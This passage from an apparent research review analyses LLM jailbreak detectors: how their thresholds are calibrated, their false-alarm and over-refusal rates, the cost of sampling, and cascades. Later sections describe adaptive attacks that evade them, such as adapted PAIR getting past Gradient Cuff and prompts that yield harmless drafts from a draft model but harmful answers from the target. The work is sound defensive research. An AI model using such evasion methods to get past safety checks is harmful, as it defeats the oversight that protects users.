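A threshold can fail when the traffic changes, even if no prompts were chosen to be difficult. *Beyond AUROC* tests this on four detectors that use a model's internals and on a windowed perplexity filter. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, the set of everyday instructions, then applied it to benign prompts written by real users in ToxicChat.

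MTK, one of the detectors, compares a prompt at each layer of the model with its nearest neighbours in a bank of reference prompts. It flagged 11.6–27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model, and the perplexity filter flagged 12.2–17.4%. On WildChat, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Chance explains only a little of this. With the 200 calibration prompts used here, a rate of up to about 9% would be unsurprising even if the new prompts came from the same source as the calibration prompts.

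Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought false alarms back to roughly 5%, but MTK's average detection rate over 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. Much of the apparent detection had depended on thresholds that also caused false alarms, which the Dolly prompts didn't reveal. A small change in the false-alarm rate can also come with a large change in detection. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of one suffix attack rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

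None of these detectors samples answers, but Gradient Cuff's threshold showed a similar weakness in *SelfGrader*'s tests.

### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts with sensitive words or ambiguous phrasing, according to *TERM* (2026), a paper introducing another jailbreak defence. One prompt asks about Harry Potter's criminal history.

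Few papers on output-based detectors report results on such tests. A close example is *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which tests detectors for diffusion language models. These models fill in an answer gradually instead of writing it from left to right. One classifier uses the model's internal states for the prompt, and another uses its states for the answer. With the prompt classifier, the system refused 12.22% of XSTest prompts, the same as the model with no defence. Using the answer classifier helped catch more attacks but led to noticeably more refusals on XSTest.

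A detector that combines both scores refused 15.56% of XSTest but only 0.74% of ordinary questions about science, mathematics and programming. The XSTest percentages are consistent with a test of 180 prompts. If that was its size, the combined detector refused six more prompts than the undefended model. Two other defences refused under 1% of the ordinary questions but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A low false-alarm rate on routine questions is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on borderline ones like those in XSTest.

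Results on OR-Bench are more mixed. In the same tests, Gradient Cuff flagged slightly fewer prompts from OR-Bench than from AlpacaEval, so its false alarms there didn't depend mainly on alarming words. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard's 2.2% on OR-Bench was also close to its 1.37% on AlpacaEval. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, which introduced MTK, reports that the method flagged 5% of ordinary prompts but only 2% of OR-Bench's. However, according to *Beyond AUROC*, MTK's bank of reference prompts includes 200 from OR-Bench, so MTK could compare the prompts it was tested on with harmless ones of the same kind.

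These sets also mix prompts that should affect an output-based detector differently. A truthful answer about Harry Potter's criminal history is harmless, so counting unsafe answers should work well unless the model refuses because of the word "criminal". A shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for is harder, because a helpful answer lists them. A guard may well label that answer unsafe, and sampling more answers would produce more such lists.

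Counting unsafe answers may raise fewer false alarms on harmless requests inside a jailbreak template. If someone wraps a request for a soup recipe in a role-play template, the answers should still be about soup. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, found that every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless requests in jailbreak templates on average. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, flagged 12.5%. An operator who wants to catch every use of a jailbreak template would count these flags as correct.

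### Working through the threshold

The binomial formula shows what these differences do to a detector that draws 20 answers. Suppose the detector counts each answer against the prompt with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least m answers count against it is

P(at least m) = Σₖ C(20, k) qᵏ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where k runs from m to 20. The three prompts below are invented:

| Answers needed to block | Routine request, q = 1% | Weakly transferring jailbreak, q = 10% | Borderline but legitimate request, q = 30% |
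|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 61% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 32% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 13% | 89% |

Blocking a prompt if any of its answers is unsafe catches 88% of these jailbreaks but also blocks 18% of routine requests. Requiring four unsafe answers, as Cai and colleagues do in their main tests, almost eliminates false alarms on routine requests, but it misses 87% of these jailbreaks and still blocks 89% of the borderline requests.

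The borderline but legitimate request draws suspicious answers more often than the jailbreak does, so any threshold that catches the jailbreak will block the legitimate request even more often. If the threshold is between 10% and 30%, sampling more answers makes the detector more likely to block the legitimate request and to pass the jailbreak.

The overall false-alarm rate depends on how many benign prompts are borderline. If 1% are borderline and the rest are routine, the four-answer rule wrongly blocks about 0.9% of all benign prompts. If 5% are borderline, it blocks about 4.5%. Nearly all of these false alarms are on borderline prompts, so a reference set that leaves them out would make the rate look close to zero. The rule that blocks for a single answer is less sensitive to the mix because it already blocks so many routine requests. Its false-alarm rate would be 19% if 1% of benign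 prompts were borderline and 22% if 5% were.

Drafts from one beam search would give different rates, but the order of the three prompts would still be a problem.

### Guard errors that don't average out

A guard's mistakes can raise q even when every answer is safe. How much harm they do depends on whether they occur at random or repeatedly on the same prompts. Suppose two guards each mislabel 5% of safe answers. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other mislabels every answer to one prompt in 20 and makes no other mistakes:

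| Rule | Benign prompts blocked, random errors | Benign prompts blocked, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 answers | 64% | 5% |
| At least 4 of 20 answers | 1.6% | 5% |

If the guard's errors are random, requiring several unsafe labels removes most of the false alarms, and a larger sample with the same 15% threshold would remove nearly all the rest. With repeated errors, the detector blocks the same 5% of prompts whether it draws 20 answers or 2,000, and it would repeatedly block users whose work involves the subjects of those prompts. A test that reports only the guard's average error per answer can't distinguish these two cases.

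*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak testing, proposes reducing random errors by running the judge model several times and counting an attack as successful only if every verdict is "harmful". If a judge calls a safe answer harmful half the time, three runs reduce the chance of a false verdict to one in eight. The paper concludes that a prompt that gets a "harmful" verdict on every run is genuinely harmful, but this doesn't follow if the judge consistently misreads that kind of answer.

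Evidence suggests that judges' errors depend on the kind of answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares automatic judges on two collections, one with a broad mix of answers and one that leaves out refusals and concentrates on ambiguous cases. Precision and F1 fell more on the ambiguous answers. Borderline requests probably draw many ambiguous answers, so guards are likely to be least reliable on these requests, where the detector relies on them most. A second guard could help if it made mistakes on different prompts, but guards trained on similar data may make many of the same mistakes.

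### Few of the flagged prompts may be malicious

When attacks are rare, most flagged prompts can be benign even at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and a detector catches 90% of malicious prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged prompts, or about 4%, are malicious.

In general, if π is the share of prompts that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the malicious share of flagged prompts is

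dπ / ( dπ + f(1 − π) )

With a detection rate of 90%, this gives:

| Malicious share of traffic | 2% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row resembles many published tests, including those of MTK and of Nikolenko and colleagues, which use equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts. If attacks were rare, most flags from a detector that looks excellent in those tests would interrupt legitimate users. Reducing false alarms would also improve the reliability of a flag far more than catching more attacks would. In the top-left cell, raising detection from 90% to 100% would only increase the share of correct flags from 4.3% to 4.8%.

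To prepare the benign data for *JailbreaksOverTime*, the researchers had Mistral answer a sample of WildChat prompts and used OpenAI's moderation service to flag toxic answers. The service flagged the answers to about 1,200 of roughly 19,700 prompts, or 6%. The researchers read the flagged prompts and found that 54 of them, or about 4.5%, were jailbreaks.

That output-based detector was crude and used only one answer per prompt. The researchers were looking only for jailbreaks, so some of the other flagged prompts may have been plain requests for forbidden content, which an operator might also want to block. Even so, the detector flagged answers to real users' prompts far more often than Cai and colleagues' results on Just-Eval would suggest.

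### When the baseline drifts

A threshold can stop working after the operator sets it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a classifier trained on the first month of prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predicted labels raised average detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate from 95.8% to 99.7%. This works only if attacks change gradually, because a classifier that misses a completely new attack will also label it benign for the next round of training.

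That classifier takes only the prompt as input, and most of its new errors came from changes in the attacks. An output-based detector may need less retraining for new wording, but its baseline can also shift when the model or its instructions change.

Hu and colleagues' results show that changing the system prompt can greatly increase refusals of benign prompts. With Llama 2's usual system prompt, the model and Gradient Cuff's first step together refused 1.2% of the benign prompts. With a system prompt containing a reminder to be responsible and avoid harmful content, the model alone refused 13.4%. On Vicuna, the corresponding figures were 0.8% and 3.4%. An operator who adds such a reminder without recalibrating could get many more false alarms from any detector that counts refusals.

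Recalibrating doesn't necessarily restore the detector's performance. Hu and colleagues reset Gradient Cuff's threshold on Llama 2 with and without the cautionary reminder in the system prompt. In both cases, they aimed for no more false alarms than the reminder alone caused. With the reminder, the system stopped 92.0% of attacks and wrongly refused 12.6% of benign prompts. Without it, the system did better on both measures, stopping 96.8% of attacks and wrongly refusing 7.0% of benign prompts.

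Replacing the target model also requires a new baseline for Gradient Cuff, whose thresholds for Llama 2 and Vicuna differ by a factor of three. The draft-based detector never uses the target's answers, so its baseline stays the same, though replacing the guard would change it. A new target can still change which jailbreaks work.

New users can also change the false-alarm rate, especially if they write in other languages. Gradient Cuff's refusal phrases are all in English, so it doesn't count a refusal written in French. A threshold based on English answers may therefore give a quite different false-alarm rate for French ones. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues report false alarms separately by language. A very small draft model may also write poorly in languages that were rare in its training data, with unpredictable effects on the guard's labels.

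An operator can recalibrate regularly on recent traffic, but attacks in that traffic can set the threshold too high. Suppose an operator had used the WildChat sample as a benign baseline without removing the 54 jailbreaks, and wanted a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The threshold would then allow about 20 of the 19,700 prompts to be flagged. If the jailbreaks had the highest scores, those 20 would all be jailbreaks, and the other 34 would fall below the threshold. The operator can reduce this risk by reading the highest-scoring prompts and removing any attacks before setting the threshold. At such a low false-alarm rate, they might need to read only a hundred or so.

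## How many answers must be sampled, and what that costs

A detector that counts unsafe answers can miss the rare ones. If each answer to a prompt has probability p of being unsafe, independently of the others, the chance that n answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer, a detector needs to bring this down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

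samples, rounded up. For small p this is about 3/p, so answers that are ten times rarer take ten times as many samples to find:

| Chance that an answer is unsafe | Samples needed | Chance that 20 samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.2% |

These sample counts are minimums. A detector that blocks only after four unsafe answers needs 76 samples at p = 10%. If it requires more than 15% of the answers to be unsafe, no number of samples will let it reliably catch a prompt with p = 1%. Detection also takes more samples when the answers are similar to each other, such as those from one beam search.

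### Harmful answers that appear after many tries

Many requests produce unsafe answers at rates this low. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a different study from the one on jailbreak transfer, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. They took one greedy answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

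| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge can produce misleading results. If it mislabelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3, so its errors can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 unless they are much more common on Llama 3.1's answers.

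Taking a hundred samples can also make a large difference. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, a common default. With one answer per request, none of the requests succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half succeeded according to a judge model. All succeeded when an answer only had to avoid a list of refusal phrases, but some of the answers that did so were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

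If all 50 requests had the same chance of success, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a chance of about 0.7% per answer. At that rate, 20 samples would contain no harmful answer 87% of the time.

The number of answers sampled can also change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, a program that rewrites requests beat a fictional-story template by 32 percentage points when the program was allowed up to 25 answers and the template only one. With five answers each, the program trailed by 50 points, although Nguyen and colleagues had also cut its separate searches from five to one.

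In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled each prompt 100 times at each of several temperatures. The average failure rate rose only from 5.5% at a temperature of zero to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Failures included harmful answers and other cases where the model should have refused.

Even one sample per prompt estimates the average failure rate without bias if there are enough prompts. Broadwater's argument that testing each prompt three times or fewer underestimates the risk is therefore wrong for the average. But three or fewer samples per prompt can't show whether a few prompts fail nearly every time or many fail occasionally. If every prompt had a 5.5% chance of failure, three samples of each would show no failure for 84% of them. This is a serious problem for a detector, because it has to classify each prompt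 separately.

### A cheaper way to estimate rare risks

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from an unsafe version of the target model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models.

To create the unsafe version, they record the target's activations on sets of safe and unsafe examples and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. But if the multiple is too large, the model writes harmful answers that the target would almost never give, and these contribute little to the estimate.

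Two adjustments keep the unsafe version close to the target. One mixes the two models' probabilities for each token, and the other switches back to the target after the first few tokens. The researchers try combinations of steering strength, mixing ratio and switching point on a tenth of the requests. For every request, they then use the combination that best matches the harmful answers the target would give.

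They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ hᵢ × P_target(yᵢ | x) / P_unsafe(yᵢ | x)

where x is the prompt, yᵢ is an answer, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the correction. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and that each is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the target. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%. In practice the fractions vary from answer to answer, and a few large ones can make the estimate unreliable.

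With 1,000 samples, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Even 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. The reference values are also imprecise, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

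The method needs the model's weights and still requires sampling hundreds of answers per prompt, so it is better suited to testing a model before release than to screening live traffic.

A small draft model also gives harmful answers more readily than the target, so it may expose a request that the target would answer harmfully only once in 10,000 tries. But the draft-based detector doesn't correct for this difference, so its unsafe-response ratio doesn't estimate the target's risk.

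### When a user can ask again

Suppose a detector samples 20 answers from the target model itself, and each answer to a certain prompt has a 1% chance of being unsafe. All 20 answers will be safe 82% of the time. This matters little if the user asks only once, because the answer they get is 99% likely to be safe. But without a detector, someone who asks 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

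A detector that draws fresh samples for each attempt and blocks on any unsafe answer would stop 18% of these attempts. That only raises the average number of attempts before the user succeeds from 100 to 122. But if the operator suspends the user after the first block, the user has only about a 4% chance of succeeding before suspension. A detector that requires four unsafe answers would block only about four attempts in 100,000, so even suspending the user after the first block would rarely help.

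An operator could also combine the samples from repeated prompts. After 15 identical requests, the detector would have 300 samples, enough for a 95% chance that at least one is unsafe. Exact matching would fail if the user changed a few words, and even innocent changes can greatly alter the risk.

Angell and colleagues had the model Grok 3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to create jailbreaks. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the paraphrase most likely to elicit one.

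A user who finds such a paraphrase also becomes easier to catch. If 19% of the target's answers are unsafe, 20 samples would include at least one unsafe answer 99% of the time, but four or more only 54% of the time. The risk that a small sample misses therefore comes mostly from persistent users whose wording rarely works, and it matters most when a single answer could do serious harm.

### Sampling during training instead

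ProbGuard, which predicts risk from the first few tokens' probabilities, needs samples only for its training labels. Huang and colleagues tested how those labels change with the number of sampled continuations, using 128 as the reference. The typical error below is the root mean square difference from the reference:

| Continuations per label | Typical error | Safe/unsafe decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|
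| 8 | 0.101 | 5.6% |
| 16 | 0.071 | 3.6% |
| 32 | 0.046 | 2.8% |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.8% |

Few decisions change even with eight continuations, probably because most prompts have a risk far from the cut-off. The result for 64 may look better than it should, because the errors shrink as they would if the smaller sets were subsets of the 128 reference samples. In that case, the set of 64 would be half of the reference it is compared with. The reference also has its own error.

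Despite these results, a live detector may need more than 16 samples per prompt. The continuations start after the model has written ten tokens, when the outcome is often partly settled. ProbGuard also learns from thousands of labels, so random errors in them can partly cancel out, whereas a live detector has to judge each prompt from one set of samples. Labelling 3,000 prompts with 16 continuations each takes at least 48,000 answers, but the operator has to generate them only once.

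### Calls and delays

Gradient Cuff samples ten answers to the original prompt and ten to each of ten versions with changed embeddings, for a total of 110. On one Llama 2 prompt, Hu and colleagues found that generating one answer took 0.42 seconds and generating all 110 in a single batch took 11.2 times as long. The first step, which generates ten answers, took 0.97 seconds. Their claim that the running time can increase by only 1.3 times covers only this step.

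Batching saves time because generating one answer at a time leaves much of a graphics processor idle. On a busy server, other users' requests would fill that capacity, so the processing time used could be much closer to that of 110 separate answers. Batching also takes more memory, and on Vicuna, Gradient Cuff raised peak use from 26 to 42 gigabytes.

If an operator can make more calls, testing more changes to the prompt seems more useful than sampling more answers for each change. Increasing the total from 10 to 40 calls raised Gradient Cuff's average detection rate by 13.7 percentage points when the extra calls tested new changes, but by only 2.6 points when they sampled more answers per change.

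The table compares the main approaches. The timings come from different processors, models and answer lengths, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Approach | Model calls | Extra delay | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt guard (Llama Guard 2) | One guard call | 0.3–0.4 s | Prompt |
| Probe | None beyond the target's own | Very small | Target's activations |
| Response guard (Llama Guard 2) | One guard call after the full answer | Up to 8.8 s on Phi-3 and over 334 s on Qwen 1.5 to block an attack, including the answer | Prompt and answer |
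| Draft-based detector | 20 drafts and 20 guard checks | 0.4–1.4 s | Prompt |
| SmoothLLM | 110 answers in this comparison | 3.8 s | Ability to send altered prompts |
| Gradient Cuff | 10 answers if step 1 blocks, otherwise 110 | 0.6 s or about 4.2 s | Target's embeddings |
| JailGuard | Eight answers | No comparable timing | Ability to send altered prompts |
| ProbGuard | First ten tokens of the target's answer and one guard call | About 0.04 s on average over 1,000 prompts | Top 50 token probabilities |

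Among the other detectors that use token probabilities, MULI and FJD need only the first token, SPD usually needs five and SENTRY ten. This is a substantial advantage over Gradient Cuff, but customers can't use these four detectors if the company providing the model hides its token probabilities.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues measured delay as the response time with each guard minus the response time without it. Most guards added no more than about half a second on harmless prompts, but Gradient Cuff was among the slowest. On attacks, some prompt guards had a negative delay, because blocking a prompt saved the time the target model would have taken to answer.

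An operator can also reduce the delay by running the check while the target model answers. SelfDefend, which runs a second language model this way, added almost no delay. But the target model then spends some computation on prompts that the check later blocks.

### Most savings come from blocked prompts

Cai and colleagues report that their draft-based detector reduced response time by 97% compared with a response guard when protecting Llama 3 70B. For AutoDAN attacks, the average time fell from 101.6 seconds to under one second. These averages include only attacks that the detector correctly blocked.

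The draft-based detector saves no time on a harmless prompt, because the target still has to answer it. The detector adds a delay, which the researchers report as 0.59%. This percentage is small partly because the target was slow. If an answer takes 100 seconds, the delay is about 0.6 seconds, which would add 12% to a five-second answer. Users of a streaming chatbot would also notice the delay more, because it comes before the first word.

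If the check takes d seconds and a full answer takes A seconds, the detector saves time over answering every prompt only if it blocks more than a fraction d/A of prompts. With a one-second check, that is 1% of prompts if answers take 100 seconds and 20% if they take five. If only one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, most of the prompts blocked at either rate would be harmless.

The delay also understates the amount of computation. A language model's arithmetic grows roughly with its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and reads 20 drafts, so it does about as much arithmetic as a 160-billion-parameter model reading one draft. If each draft is as long as the target's answer, that is more than twice the arithmetic a 70-billion-parameter target does to write the answer. Llama Guard 2 is still much faster because it can process many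 tokens at once, while the target has to write them one at a time. Shorter drafts would reduce the computation.

Stopping early saves little sampling on harmless prompts, which make up most traffic. Suppose a detector draws up to 20 independent answers one at a time and blocks a prompt when four are unsafe. It can block an obvious attack after four answers, but it can't clear a harmless prompt until 17 answers have been safe, so it saves at most three answers. Drawing answers one at a time would also take longer than drawing them in a batch.

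### Sampling only the suspicious prompts

A cascade uses a cheap check on every prompt to decide which ones get a more expensive check. If the first check costs c, the second costs C, and a share s of prompts goes on to the second, the average cost is

c + sC

Sending 5% of prompts to a detector that needs 110 answers would therefore average 5.5 answers per prompt, plus the cheap check.

Gradient Cuff already has two steps, but its first step ends sampling early only for the prompts it blocks. The model and the first step together refused about 1% of the harmless test prompts, so nearly all of them needed the full 110 answers. To reduce computation on ordinary traffic, the first check has to let harmless prompts through without further sampling.

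Researchers have used or proposed this arrangement in several systems. Anthropic's probe selects exchanges for a larger classifier, and the template test in *JailbreaksOverTime* runs only if the target's first answer looks harmful. Huang and colleagues cite work by McKenzie and colleagues that uses probes to filter inputs for monitors that need more compute.

A cascade's second check can't catch an attack that the first one misses. Suppose a lenient prompt guard sends 90% of malicious prompts and 5% of benign ones on to sampling, which then flags 80% of those malicious prompts and 20% of those benign ones. The cascade catches 72% of malicious prompts and falsely flags 1% of benign ones. The example assumes a rate as high as 20% because the benign prompts that the first check flags are often borderline ones that also draw suspicious answers.

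The first check is especially important when sampling is meant to catch disguised requests. If an operator sampled only the prompts that Llama Guard 2 flags at its normal threshold, the draft-based detector would never run on the AutoDAN prompts that the guard misses, which are more than a quarter of those written against Llama 3 70B. A lower threshold would pass more of them to the detector, but also more harmless prompts. A probe on the target model might miss different attacks. The operator could also sample any prompt that closely resembles one the same user has just sent, which would direct the extra computation at people who keep asking.

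## Does the signal survive an attacker who knows the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and writes prompts to evade it. Most attack programs tested so far only had to get past the target model's safety training, so the reported detection rates may be too high for an adaptive attacker.

Output-based detection may have an advantage against an attacker who knows the detector. If the detector samples answers from the target model itself, the attacker must get that model to give the user a harmful answer but give the detector normal ones.

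### Harm and concealment in the same model

Suppose a detector samples 20 answers from the target, and each answer has probability p of being unsafe, including the one the user would get. If the detector blocks the prompt when at least m answers are unsafe, the chance that the user gets a harmful answer is

p × P(fewer than m of the 20 answers are unsafe)

| Chance that an answer is unsafe | Harmful answer reaches the user, m = 1 | Harmful answer reaches the user, m = 4 |
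|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 15% | 0.6% | 9.7% |
| 50% | Below 0.001% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the answers are independent and the guard labels them correctly. The detector then always blocks a jailbreak that works every time, and any attempt, however worded, has less than a 2% chance of success under the stricter rule and less than a 10% chance under the other. But if the target disguises its harmful answers, the guard may label them safe, and a prompt that reliably produces them could get through. A low chance per attempt may also be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

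The conflict is weaker for detectors that count refusals, because a jailbreak that always works produces none. Gradient Cuff can still catch one if small changes to its embeddings make the model refuse, so the defence depends on how hard it is to find jailbreaks that still work after such changes.

### Adapted attacks on Gradient Cuff

Hu and colleagues tested this by adapting PAIR, TAP and GCG to take the detector into account. The table gives the share of malicious prompts that the system stopped at its 5% setting, including those that the model itself refused:

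| Target and attack | Ordinary version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2, TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna, TAP | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Five of the six results barely changed, and with 100 harmful requests per attack, those differences could be due to chance. The exception is PAIR on Vicuna, where the share of prompts stopped fell by almost half, to 35.6%, which is too large a drop for chance to explain. Some of that 35.6% must be Vicuna's own refusals, so the detector's contribution may be quite small. Even so, the relative differences that Hu and colleagues report imply that rival defenses did worse on the same prompts, with SmoothLLM stopping about 19% and a perplexity filter about 20%.

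The results for GCG support the idea that evading the detector makes a jailbreak harder to find. Adapting the attack did lower the gradient norms, but not by enough:

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median norm, ordinary GCG | 876 | 1,013 |
| Median norm, adapted GCG | 636 | 930 |
| 25th percentile, adapted GCG | 375 | 693 |
| Detection threshold | 131 | 429 |

Hu and colleagues explain that a suffix adapted to the detector has to work on both the original prompt and altered versions of it, which makes the search much harder. PAIR produces fluent prompts, which may depend less on their exact embeddings than GCG's strings do.

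Adapted GCG requires the model's weights and details of the detector's settings, but adapted PAIR requires only the target's replies. Keeping a model's weights private therefore wouldn't prevent adapted PAIR, which gained the most and was the only adaptation that clearly worked.

A better search could lower these figures further, so they are best read as upper limits on detection. TAP is closely related to PAIR and needs the same access, yet adapting it barely helped on Vicuna, so the outcome may depend a lot on how well the researchers adapted each attack. They also didn't adapt AutoDAN, whose unadapted prompts were already the hardest for Gradient Cuff to detect on Vicuna.

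The developers of MTK, the detector that follows a prompt's activations through the model's layers, also tested it against adaptive attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports a detection rate of 85% on Vicuna 7B, but the rate might be much lower at a threshold that an operator could use. In *Beyond AUROC*, MTK with a threshold set on Dolly's everyday instructions caught 92.9% of GCG-style prompts on Llama 2, close to the 95% that its developers reported, but that kind of threshold caused too many false alarms on real users' prompts.

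### When a separate model writes the answers

A draft-based detector loses the advantage of measuring the target because it measures the draft model instead. A prompt can therefore evade it by drawing harmful answers from the target and harmless drafts from the draft model. Many of AutoDAN's prompts already transfer poorly to small models, even without being designed to evade a draft model, and requests that only the target can decode may also transfer poorly.

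The attacker still faces some obstacles. The draft model's refusals count against the prompt, and Llama Guard 2, which receives the prompt with every draft, may detect the malicious request even if the draft model doesn't.

Cai and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but report no test of one. They argue that an attacker would have to search for wording that affects the two models differently, and that this is difficult because the models divide text into different tokens. GCG, which uses gradients to choose individual tokens, would need tokens that both models share. This makes this type of attack harder, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could search only the shared tokens.

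The argument doesn't apply to attackers who work with ordinary text, because a person or language model rewriting a prompt doesn't need to know how either model divides it into tokens. PAIR works this way, and after adaptation it got past Gradient Cuff more often than the other attacks did.

They also point out that their draft models detect attacks well despite having different vocabularies from the targets. This shows that detecting ordinary attacks doesn't require a shared vocabulary. It doesn't show whether different vocabularies prevent evasion, because the test prompts came from programs designed to get past only the target, not the detector.

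An operator could keep the choice of draft model secret or change it from time to time. That might help, but the reported detection rates don't measure whether it does, and a switch to a less sensitive draft model could cause the detector to miss more of the ordinary attacks.

### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem earlier with adversarial examples. These are images altered, often too slightly to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. Many researchers tried to detect them by looking for statistical differences from natural images.

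*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed how to evade ten such detectors. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in use. The paper concludes that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not intrinsic. The detectors had picked up traces of particular attacks, which other attacks could avoid leaving.

Later work helps to explain why detection was harder than it looked. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that is reliable against changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that is reliable against changes up to ε/2. The construction has two steps:

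1. If the detector accepts an image, use the label it gives.
2. If the detector rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The original image is then within the search distance, and a reliable detector accepts it, so the search can always find an accepted image. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is reliable up to that distance, so an image it accepts there has the correct label.

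The theorem offers a way to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose a paper claims that its detector is 90% reliable on a standard set of small images when each pixel can change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The theorem then implies a classifier that is 90% reliable against changes of up to 4 levels, but the best known classifier at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Researchers who re-examined many of these detectors broke them completely.

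The search in step 2 would take far too much computation in practice, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out such detectors. But Tramèr argues that reliability seems to be limited more by data than by computation, and the construction needs no extra data. A claim about detection therefore deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about classification.

The theorem doesn't directly limit jailbreak detectors, because it assumes that the attacker makes changes of limited size. Someone writing a jailbreak can reword the whole request, which probably makes detection harder. The more useful lesson is that a statistical difference between today's attacks and harmless inputs is weak evidence that future attacks will differ in the same way, especially once attackers know what the detector measures.

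### Testing batches of inputs

Another response is to look for attacks across many inputs instead of judging each one alone. An attacker who refines a prompt over many attempts may leave a detectable pattern even if every attempt passes a single-prompt detector.

The statistical tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. One set is a reference of inputs known to be clean, and the other is a batch of recent inputs. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this to images and sets the threshold with a permutation test. It pools the two sets, divides the pool at random many times, and calculates the difference between the two parts each time. If the difference between the original two sets exceeds 95% of these random ones, the test flags the batch. When the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference, the test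 flags it at most about 5% of the time.

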